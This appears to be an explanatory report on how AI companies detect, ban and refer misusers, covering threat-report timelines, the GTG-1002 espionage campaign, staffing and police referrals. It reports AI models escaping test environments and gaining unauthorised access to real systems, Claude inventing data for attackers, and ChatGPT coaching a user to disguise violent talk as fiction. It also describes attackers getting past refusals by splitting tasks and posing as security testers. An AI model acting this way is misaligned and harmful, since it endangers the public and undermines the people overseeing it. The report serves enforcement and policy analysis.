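GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one attack, the thieves used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

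The same group used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. The takeover took only three hours, so a response measured in weeks gives such a group time to attack many more victims. They may also have used Claude through other accounts before and after those three weeks.

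The table gives the available dates for these and other cases. Anthropic reported all of them except the last, which is from OpenAI's October 2025 report.

| Case | First dated activity | Detected | Banned | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GTG-50014, data theft and extortion | Not given | Not given | Not given | One stolen key used for about three weeks |
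| GTG-50029, hacktivist | Spring 2026 | Not given | Not given | Campaign lasted a month |
| GTG-54002, fake news sites | Mid-2025 | Not given | Not given | At least 81 days (estimate) |
| GTG-27005, drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | Not given | Not given | At most three and a half months (estimate) |
| GTG-54009, surveillance platform | Not given | Not given | June 2026 | Not given |
| Chikungunya platform | Not given | May 2026 | May 2026 | Under a month from detection to ban |
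| Bird flu research | Not given | May 2026 | Not given | Several weeks of use |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

None of the cases has both a start date and a ban date, so the two estimates rely on the period Anthropic's report covers. The fake news sites published their near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the ban came at least 81 days later. Anthropic says it disrupted this operation early, before it had built a real audience, but by then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles.

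The timing of a ban matters more when the misuse is aimed at an event with a fixed date. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce news articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. By the same reasoning, Anthropic must have banned the account at least 64 days after the vote.

A delay in banning a user does less harm if other safeguards have already limited what the user can get. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments to adapt the virus to mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers had restricted this work to its weakest models, which the company estimates provided mainly clerical help.

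### The case for publishing, and its costs

Public reports help investigators recognise actors they have already encountered under another name. OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. OpenAI also compared some Chinese-language accounts with public reports from the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account had the same email address that an attacker had reportedly used to send phishing messages. A small team can make such connections without negotiating a private data-sharing agreement.

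Companies choose which cases to report, so they can leave out those that embarrass them. Anthropic has published some of its failures. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, but the safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into smaller tasks. Including this failure makes the report more credible, but readers still cannot tell how many worse ones Anthropic left out.

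Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. They can look up a domain's registration date or compare an archived post with Anthropic's description, but they can't read the prompts or confirm that two accounts belong to the same person. Other organisations sometimes support part of a case. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006. Microsoft's description is good evidence that the attacks happened, but not that Claude helped with them. An independent auditor could check more of the evidence by reading a random sample of the case files, including unpublished ones.

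Some evidence supports the third objection, that details may teach offenders. After months of online discussion about em dashes as a sign of AI writing, a scam network asked ChatGPT to remove them from its messages. Anthropic also says the autonomous attack method it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of actor it investigated. Its report may have helped spread the method, but the attackers could also have learned it from freely available hacking frameworks or worked it out themselves.

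The companies can reduce this risk by publishing the general method and sharing the exact detection signals privately. Anthropic did something similar in its biology cases, where it withheld the specific agents and research techniques. In hacking cases, it makes sense to warn victims and security companies before publishing, because an operator like GTG-20006 can rebuild its malware once it knows what defenders look for.

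### Figures that would help with staffing

A company can estimate how many investigators it needs the same way it estimates how many reviewers it needs, from the number of cases and the hours each one takes. Threat reports would be much more useful for this estimate if they gave, for each kind of harm, the number of cases opened and the typical hours per case.

Developers should also divide the time to a ban into stages: from the first violation to the first flag, from the flag to a person opening the case, and from then to the ban. If an attacker typically lasts 25 days and the first flag comes after 20, hiring more investigators won't help much, and the company should improve its detection. If 20 days pass between the flag and someone opening the case, the company needs more staff. Reporting the slowest tenth of cases alongside the median would also help, since a few long-running attackers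 could cause much of the harm. In its 2026 report, Microsoft similarly advises security teams to track how quickly they deal with threats instead of how many software patches they install.

Another useful figure is how many banned actors return and how soon, because each return can mean another investigation. Companies should also say when they change their detectors, so that readers don't mistake better detection for more abuse.

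Measuring the overall rate of misuse would require a different kind of study. If 1 in 100,000 users attempts serious misuse, a team reviewing 10,000 random accounts would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases. It could instead review a larger share of the accounts its classifiers score as risky and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to represent all users. The estimate would still be rough, because one case among the low-scoring accounts could represent thousands of users.

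## Responding to a new kind of misuse campaign

When a new kind of misuse campaign appears, the company may have no rule against the abuse, no way to detect it and no reviewers who recognise it, all of which it has in a routine investigation. Staff then need incident response, the emergency steps that computer security teams use for break-ins. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response to advanced AI models in four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The framework covers changes to a model already in use, up to an emergency shutdown, but most misuse campaigns call for narrower action against particular accounts.

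### From the first alarm to the review

Suppose the network intruder now has an AI agent attacking thirty companies at once, and a reviewer opens one of his accounts at midnight. The reviewer declares a severity level, which determines who has to stop their other work. A company might reserve the highest level for ongoing harm that current safeguards aren't stopping and victims can't easily undo. It makes sense to start high when in doubt, because victims can lose their data if the response starts slowly, which is worse than a few people losing a night's sleep to a false alarm.

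The company then names one person to lead the response. The lead decides which accounts to close, borrows staff from other teams, approves messages to victims, and records each decision and when it was made. Someone else should run the investigation, because a person busy reading server logs will lose track of who has phoned which victim.

Before closing an account, staff copy its conversations, login records, payment details and files, because automatic deletion might otherwise erase them. They also record who made the copy and when, in case the police need the copy.

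Containment means closing accounts, disabling API keys and blocking any distinctive instructions the attacker's software sends. This is harder when the attacker has stolen other customers' keys. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, who extracted several providers' keys from an AI vendor's testing system and used them to continue the attacks. The actor then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. Closing the actor's own accounts would have left the vendor's keys working. A provider also has to disable the stolen keys, which may interrupt a legitimate product, and help their owner find the leak before the attacker steals the replacements.

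Once staff know what the attack looks like, they search stored activity for earlier victims and for accounts the attacker no longer uses. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. No customer had misused Claude in those cases, but a search for past misuse also starts with a newly discovered problem and looks for earlier cases of it.

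Victims need a warning before that search is finished. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes GTG-2002, an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay after receiving a ransom note. A warning ten days after the note would have come at least a week too late, so a short early message about a stolen password is more useful than a complete account later.

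Changing the classifiers takes longer. Anthropic identified the GTG-2002 activity in June 2025, and by August it had begun building a classifier and another method to detect it. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a different group that was also using Claude Code, with a similar cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic does not say whether the new tools were ready by then or helped to catch the group.

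Afterwards, staff use the lead's log to see where the response lost time. The review should also cover human mistakes. When Anthropic examined its checks on model training environments, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct automated flags as false alarms. More monitors would not have fixed that, and the company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Banning at once or watching longer

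An immediate ban stops the accounts investigators know about, but it warns the operator and may leave other accounts undiscovered. Facebook (2018) describes how its security team decides when to act. The team waits while it is still learning about a campaign and acts once further analysis yields little. It waits longer with skilled operators than with amateurs, whom it can usually find again. If someone may be in physical danger, it acts immediately. An approaching election can justify acting sooner to limit the harm, or later so that the operator has no time to regroup.

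Facebook has investigated some campaigns for many months before removing their accounts, because removing accounts too early hides the extent of the network (*Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, 2018). But when the FBI sent a tip on 4 November 2018, just before the US midterm elections, Facebook immediately blocked the accounts it found (*More Information About Last Week’s Takedowns*, 2018). Its parent company, Meta, prefers to remove a whole network together, a method it calls "Network Disruption" (*Security*).

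Suppose an operator attacks three new companies a day, spread evenly over ten accounts, and investigators know about four of the accounts. If they ban those four now, the operator keeps 60% of his capacity. He also becomes more careful, so they need another 20 days to find the other six accounts, and he attacks 36 more companies. If they watch for five days, find all ten accounts and ban them together, he attacks 15. Watching therefore leads to fewer attacks when

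d < s × T

Here d is the number of days of watching needed to find the whole network, s is the share of activity that would continue after an immediate ban, and T is the number of days needed to find the rest of the network after that ban. In this example, s × T is 12 days, so watching is worthwhile if it takes five days but not if it takes 15.

Investigators can only guess at d, because they don't know how many accounts they have yet to find. The formula also gives every victim equal weight. If the next target is a hospital, the lead should probably ban the accounts the team has found and accept a longer search.

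An AI provider has more reason to act early than Facebook did, because its own model does much of the attacker's work while the provider watches. The provider can reduce the harm by slowing the accounts or making the model refuse more requests. If that halves the rate of attacks, there would be seven or eight victims over five days of watching instead of 15, though a skilled operator may notice the change.

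### How Anthropic responded to GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection only to mid-September 2025. The SANS Institute wrote in an account of a later congressional hearing that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. The attacks therefore probably began in the first half of September.

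The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, until roughly the end of September. It banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting to ban them all at once. The speed of the attacks supports that choice. In the report's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw and another two to six to extract a database. Even at the slower pace, 24 such attacks could run back to back in ten days, and the operators worked on several targets at once. Most attempts failed, but delaying the bans would have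 allowed many more. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts or the dates of the bans, so outsiders can't tell whether the early bans prompted the operators to move to other accounts.

The company says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", as well as authorities and industry partners. It does not say when, or whether it also warned targets that had kept the attackers out. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detection. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing information about new AI threats with the government, and ways to share it with one another.

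By November, Anthropic had improved its cyber classifiers, but its system for detecting autonomous attacks early was still a prototype. After the study of 832 banned accounts, it updated the classifiers again to detect the highest-risk actors and widened its other detections.

### Doubts about the evidence

Much of the criticism concerned the missing indicators. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an academic's commentary, calls them the main omission from Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also criticized their absence and said existing tools could already detect the techniques. The Stack quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

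Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers the complaint, because those organisations could search their networks for the indicators. Other defenders still could not, and the public had no way to check Anthropic's account. If Beaumont is right that existing tools detect the techniques, the indicators matter more for checking that account than for defence.

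Critics also questioned how much the AI did alone. Anthropic estimated that it did 80–90% of the tactical work, but Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said outsiders still didn't know how often humans intervened or which tasks AI had sped up. Klein acknowledged that people had built the software, which was the hardest part, and that they reviewed results before each next step. He thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten without AI. That is still a large gain for the attackers, but calling the AI "autonomous" overstates its independence.

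Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and a 9-to-6 working day with weekends off. MITRE lists the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested they wanted to be seen.

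The day after its announcement, Anthropic corrected an important figure from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The SANS Institute's account of the December hearing still used the old figure. Someone outside the investigation should check such numbers against the preserved logs before publication, because corrections don't reach everyone who repeats the original.

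### Who can help in a surge

Surge staffing means temporarily moving or hiring people to handle a sudden rise in cases. The quickest source of extra staff is an on-call rotation, in which staff take turns being available outside working hours. If the GTG-1002 operators kept Chinese office hours, their day ran from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. With six trained people, each would be on call one week in six. The person on call can safely confirm an alarm, preserve the evidence, suspend an account and wake the lead, and can leave attribution until morning.

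Engineers from other teams can write searches of past activity, disable keys and deploy a new filter. They already know the company's systems, and many engineering tasks don't require reading private conversations. But most of these engineers have never judged whether a user broke a rule, so trained reviewers should still make those decisions.

Contractors are better suited to the ordinary queue, where they can take over spam cases and simple appeals and free experienced reviewers for the incident. The company has to sign the contracts and train the contractors before an incident, or its reviewers will spend the emergency training them. It makes little sense to give new contractors weapons cases or authority over a suspected spy's accounts.

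Outside experts can answer narrow questions, such as whether a piece of code exploits a real flaw, often from the code alone. In 2018, Facebook already had contracts with security firms and universities, and a tip from one vendor, FireEye, led it to a network of Iranian accounts. For that year's US midterms, Facebook gathered specialists from across the company in a "war room" to deal with problems as they arose.

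AI models can also provide extra capacity. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 data. But Claude had overstated its findings and invented some data while working for the attackers, so investigators need to check its conclusions before they ban anyone.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It disclosed the move on 31 August in a post that also discussed its July incidents, but the move was part of an effort that began in early April. eSecurity Planet also describes it as part of an earlier security push. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced attackers might target its Mythos model, its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure quickly; it did not cite customer misuse as a reason.

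Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers were away for ten weeks, the company gave up 1,500 engineer-weeks of product work.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic also paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. It searched past test transcripts and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

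The April effort shows that a large AI company can redirect many engineers when its leaders consider the work urgent. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because the listed results, such as removing unneeded access and blocking outbound network traffic, came from engineering work. Product engineers could not have taken over biological weapons cases as easily.

### What the ordinary queue loses

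A surge takes people away from work that continues to arrive. Suppose ten of the 21 appeal reviewers in the earlier example spend two weeks on an incident. The other 11 can clear only 1,320 of the 2,000 appeals that arrive each week, even if they spend all their working hours on cases, so 1,360 appeals are waiting when their colleagues return. At full capacity, all 21 reviewers clear 520 more appeals than arrive each week, so they need more than two and a half weeks to catch up. Some wrongly banned customers who had no part in the attack would wait longer for a decision.

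Staff may also postpone work whose delay is harder to notice, such as updating old detection rules, checking whether reviewers agree, or searching for the next reseller relay. A company should decide before an emergency which work can wait. Spam reviews usually can, but the staff who handle child-safety reports should not be reassigned, because those reports can't wait. Figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) come to about 190 child-safety reports a week in late 2025.

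The company can also reduce the number of new cases. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its staff could check them, so it froze changes for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. An enforcement team can't stop users from sending messages, but the company can delay a new feature or limit sign-ups until reviewers catch up.

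## Reporting users to police and biosecurity authorities

Child-safety reports can't wait, partly because US law requires companies to send them. No federal law requires an AI company to call the police about a user who seems to be planning a shooting. A company that calls anyway is making a referral, which is a voluntary report of a user to police or another authority. Companies also hand over data when a government demands it.

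### Reports, demands and referrals

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. Providers don't have to search for the material, but the largest ones risk fines of up to $1 million if they knowingly and repeatedly fail to report it. According to OpenAI, NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to police. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of offenders is probably lower, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image, and it counts additions to earlier reports as new ones.

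Some disclosures of user data begin with a legal demand from a government. Police usually need a search warrant to get the content of a conversation, but a subpoena, which often doesn't require a judge's approval, can be enough to get a name, email address or payment record. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests and 620 non-content requests for January to June 2026, up from 75 and 224 in the previous six months. In that earlier period, OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 content cases and 146 of the 224 non-content cases. It reported 0–249 national security demands, since US law allows it to give only a range.

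Police can also ask for data without a warrant when someone's life may be in danger. The company can choose whether to answer these emergency requests. OpenAI received ten in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case.

In a referral, the company contacts the authorities on its own initiative. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from volunteering users' messages to the government. It makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with email and data storage in mind, and how it applies to chatbots is not fully settled. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports OpenAI's only official count, which the company published on 30 October.

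| Disclosure | Who starts it | US rule | OpenAI's latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-abuse report | Company | Compulsory once the company knows | 126,597 (January–June 2026) |
| Legal demand | Government | Compulsory if valid | 766 (January–June 2026) |
| Emergency request | Police | Company may answer | 28 (January–June 2026) |
| Referral | Company | Company may refer in an emergency | Over 200 (July–September 2026) |

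The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than US law by requiring a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. OpenAI publishes reports on ChatGPT under the Act, but it is less clear whether the duty to inform authorities covers an ordinary private chat.

### Judging intent, means, target and timing

OpenAI has not published the structured criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is "imminent and credible", but it says reviewers look for the target, means and timing of the planned violence. Reviewers also have to judge whether the user intends any violence at all.

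Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for help with a story about a shooting at a warehouse. A reviewer would look for signs that he intends to carry out a real shooting, such as a grievance against a real manager, a farewell note, or a return to the subject after the story is finished. Presenting the request as fiction is weak evidence either way, since both novelists and people trying to get around a refusal do it.

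Evidence of means might be a photograph of a gun or a question about ammunition for a particular gun model. To verify the target, the reviewer could check whether the warehouse exists and whether the man has worked there. Evidence of timing might be a date or a remark such as "after my last shift". These details matter more in combination, because thousands of people own the same gun and many dislike their manager, but few also ask when the building is fullest.

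Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a hard case in which a teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing an attack on his school. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. These uploads are strong evidence that he had the means and a target, but he called the role-play a fantasy, and the article mentions no date for an attack. OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting the police, and employees know of no violence by him since. The company did report a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

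OpenAI discussed about ten such cases at a meeting in the summer of 2025 to settle its criteria. The investigations team wanted to refer many more than the 15 to 30 cases the company typically reported each year. The legal team argued for more privacy and warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said the company's reviewers might refer users to police over imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. The company did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy. The word "imminent" causes much of the difficulty. A user who says they will attack tomorrow meets that standard, but a person can prepare an attack for months without writing anything that looks urgent to a reviewer.

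### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and human reviewers examined it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to the Canadian government. The reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but told no one, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

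The evidence for the internal debate is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the account, and that some saw a risk of real violence and urged managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI's letter does not mention a disagreement.

Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. OpenAI acknowledges that she used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. According to a later Mother Jones article based on her chat history and unnamed sources, she moved to that account soon after the ban, and ChatGPT then advised her to present violent talk as fiction. The article says she repeatedly discussed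 building and using firearms over the following months, and that ChatGPT sometimes refused a question but answered when she tried again. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions about the second account.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educator at her former school, before killing herself. The Journal revealed the banned account 11 days later. OpenAI's letter followed on 26 February.

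In the letter, O'Leary said the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to state the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence.

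According to the letter, OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of the change may have come before the shooting. If it did, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to users it had recently banned for violence. Rechecking old cases takes reviewers away from new ones, but a company that bans few people for violence could probably recheck them whenever it lowers its threshold for referrals.

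A referral in June might not have prevented the attack. Police would have learned about the first account eight months before the attack, and Canadian officers might have combined that information with what they already knew, or visited once and closed the case. Other services also had evidence. Van Rootselaar allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an American accused of advising and paying her in private messages on Discord. That person has pleaded not guilty, and the court documents do not mention ChatGPT.

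### The lawsuits and OpenAI's replies

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Days later, on 29 April, families and a survivor filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco. Their central allegation, according to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026), is that safety staff urged a referral and the company's leaders closed the account instead.

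Families filed thirty more suits on 2 September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts the province's case as the 38th about the shooting in that court. The province alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to warn the police, restored ChatGPT access to a user it had removed for violence, and aided the attack. It wants to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a replacement school.

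British Columbia relies partly on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a therapist whose patient had killed a young woman. The state's supreme court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a therapist treats patients personally and is trained to judge danger, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and uses software to screen most of their messages first. Sharma notes that no court has decided whether this duty applies to an AI company.

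As of late September, OpenAI had not answered the substance of any Tumbler Ridge suit. It says it will respond in the appropriate forum, which it argues is British Columbia. The province's claims about who overruled whom therefore remain allegations. The province plans to amend its complaint once it gets the chat logs.

OpenAI denies responsibility in a separate case, the April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. Newsmax reports that the accused, who has pleaded not guilty, had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT. In the two hours before the attack, he asked how to operate two guns and when the student union was busiest. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. A company spokeswoman said ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" and that OpenAI gave the suspected account to police after the attack.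 If the plan became clear only in those two hours, a referral could have helped only if a reviewer was on duty and knew whom to call.

### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI made at least 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly pace of at least 800. That is about 27 times the upper end of the earlier range, if both figures measure the same thing.

A rise like that would require many more investigators. Suppose investigators examine five serious cases for each one they refer, spend ten hours on each case, and have 24 hours a week for casework. Thirty referrals a year would then take 375 hours a quarter, which is slightly more than one investigator can cover. Two hundred referrals a quarter would take 10,000 hours and require 32 investigators.

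Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. To support its claim that referrals are disrupting violent plots, the company linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

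The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, and OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter it was describing. The case still shows that a referral can reach police on another continent. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. An investigator would probably want both, because a violent reply means something different if the user asked for it three times than if the model produced it without being asked.

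The figure also came up at the Southport Inquiry, the UK public inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in July 2024. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* says that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified that the referrals were consistent with the company's safety strategy. The article says they all concerned credible and imminent attack planning, which may be too narrow because one of OpenAI's examples was cyberstalking. The article also misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

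Fishman repeated that the Tumbler Ridge account had not met the threshold in June 2025. He said experts on the legal team make these judgements and that the process has since improved. The inquiry had a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers allegedly used AI, involving 11 models and more than 70 deaths. Fishman was not surprised that ChatGPT appeared so often, because it is the most widely used chatbot. Its wide use explains the number of cases, but not its lower refusal rate in tests by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, which the inquiry also heard about. ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80%.

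### Two Anthropic reports and the CIGI study

Anthropic has not published how many referrals it makes, but two of its reports to police became public in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on the police records and press reports. In one case, on Friday 14 August, a user told Claude he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September no one had arrested or charged him.

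On 26 September, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, Anthropic staff read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and a weapon, so the decision to report them is easy to understand. The San Francisco report took more than three days, but the public records do not show whether that time was spent detecting the threat, reviewing it or finding the right officer. The delay is troubling because the threat was to Anthropic's own staff, whom it could presumably locate and protect more easily than strangers.

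Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* mentions a third case, in which police in San Antonio arrested a man over an Anthropic chat about shooting at an elementary school. The FBI had alerted them, but the article does not say who alerted the FBI. It also reports that Anthropic received no emergency requests in the second half of 2025, a count that excludes referrals the company makes on its own.

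The Florida statute under which the woman was charged covers threats that someone sends so that another person may view them. She may have thought no one would read her messages, but Anthropic's reviewers could. If the charge succeeds, her private chat may have been a crime partly because reviewers could read it.

Brinsa notes that Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company give user data to the police if it honestly believes this is needed to protect someone from serious harm. The policy does not specify who decides or how quickly. Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for that information in the websites, terms and technical documents of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta for a study published on 23 November 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they also asked two versions of each company's model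 the same five questions, twice each, which produced 60 answers. One question was who sends a conversation to a reviewer and who decides to involve the police.

According to Brinsa, the researchers concluded that all three companies put the burden on users and say little about who inside the company handles a threat. Both Claude versions said they could not flag a conversation themselves. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 claimed that high-risk conversations automatically go to human moderators in real time, but under the terms of the English-language service, the operator is not required to review anything. Llama 4 declined to answer.

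The documents are better evidence than the chatbots' answers, because a model can reliably describe its company's procedures only if its training data or instructions include them. Meta also may not run the service that uses Llama. A business that builds a chatbot on Llama has to find its own reviewer and decide when that person should call the police.

### Missed threats and false reports

A company that refers too few people may miss an attack, while one that refers too many will send police to the homes of people who were writing fiction, joking or venting. One way to compare the two is to refer a user when

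p × e × H > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the user is planning an attack, e is the chance that a referral would stop it, H is the harm of the attack, and F is the harm of a false report. Suppose the company considers an attack 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and expects referrals to stop one attack in four. It should then refer anyone with more than about a 0.4% chance of planning an attack, even though this could mean reporting up to 250 harmless people for each real attacker.

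That seems to favour reporting widely, but e, the chance that a report stops an attack, falls as the police get busier. If the extra reports cut e from 25% to 2.5%, the threshold for reporting rises to about 4%. The harm of a false report also varies. A phone call from a local officer might embarrass someone, while armed police arriving at night could get someone killed.

LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, told the Southport Inquiry it would be impractical to refer every piece of hate speech YouTube removes. He is probably right, but removed hate speech is a much larger category than credible threats to kill. OpenAI's 200-plus referrals come to a little over two a day, apparently across several countries, which police can surely handle. Rawle's warning about police capacity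 would apply if companies began forwarding unreviewed flags to avoid lawsuits or clear a review backlog.

Even when the number of referrals is manageable, police need to investigate them well. Prevent, the UK's counter-terrorism programme, received three referrals about the Southport killer before the attack. The Independent's *Southport killer referral ‘would have continued if officer saw internet history’* reports that the police sergeant who closed the first referral told the inquiry she would have sent him for further support if she had seen what he had searched for at school. An AI company could help by sending the relevant conversations with a short explanation of its concern, instead of a name and one alarming sentence.

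Companies can send child-abuse reports to a single organization, NCMEC, whose staff check them before police do. The US has no equivalent clearinghouse for violent threats, so each company has to work out where the user lives and which police force will respond. Small providers will find this particularly hard.

Reporting users also seriously intrudes on their privacy. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they would never act on, and some may stop looking for help if they expect a police visit. But threat-assessment sources told Mother Jones that they are seeing more high-risk cases involving chatbots, though these cases are confidential and outsiders can't count them.

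OpenAI is adding responses that don't involve the police. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. It plans to tell parents when this happens to a teenager's account. These measures suit doubtful cases like the Texas role-play, unless the parents are the intended victims.

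### Where a biological case would go

Suppose a user in Canada asks an American company's model to help plan experiments that would let a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. He says a laboratory in Britain will do the work. The company's biology classifier blocks the request, and an expert reviewer finds the plan technically serious.

The FBI is the obvious first contact because its field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. US government guidance tells companies that make custom DNA to contact these coordinators about suspicious customers. AI companies appear to have no equivalent published guidance. Their investigators can still call the same coordinators, but have no official standard for when to call or what to send.

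In Canada, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could investigate the user, and the Public Health Agency of Canada licenses laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In Britain, reports would most naturally go to Counter Terrorism Policing and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates laboratory containment. The HSE could find out fairly quickly whether the user's laboratory has approval for such work. If it does, the user may be an ordinary virologist.

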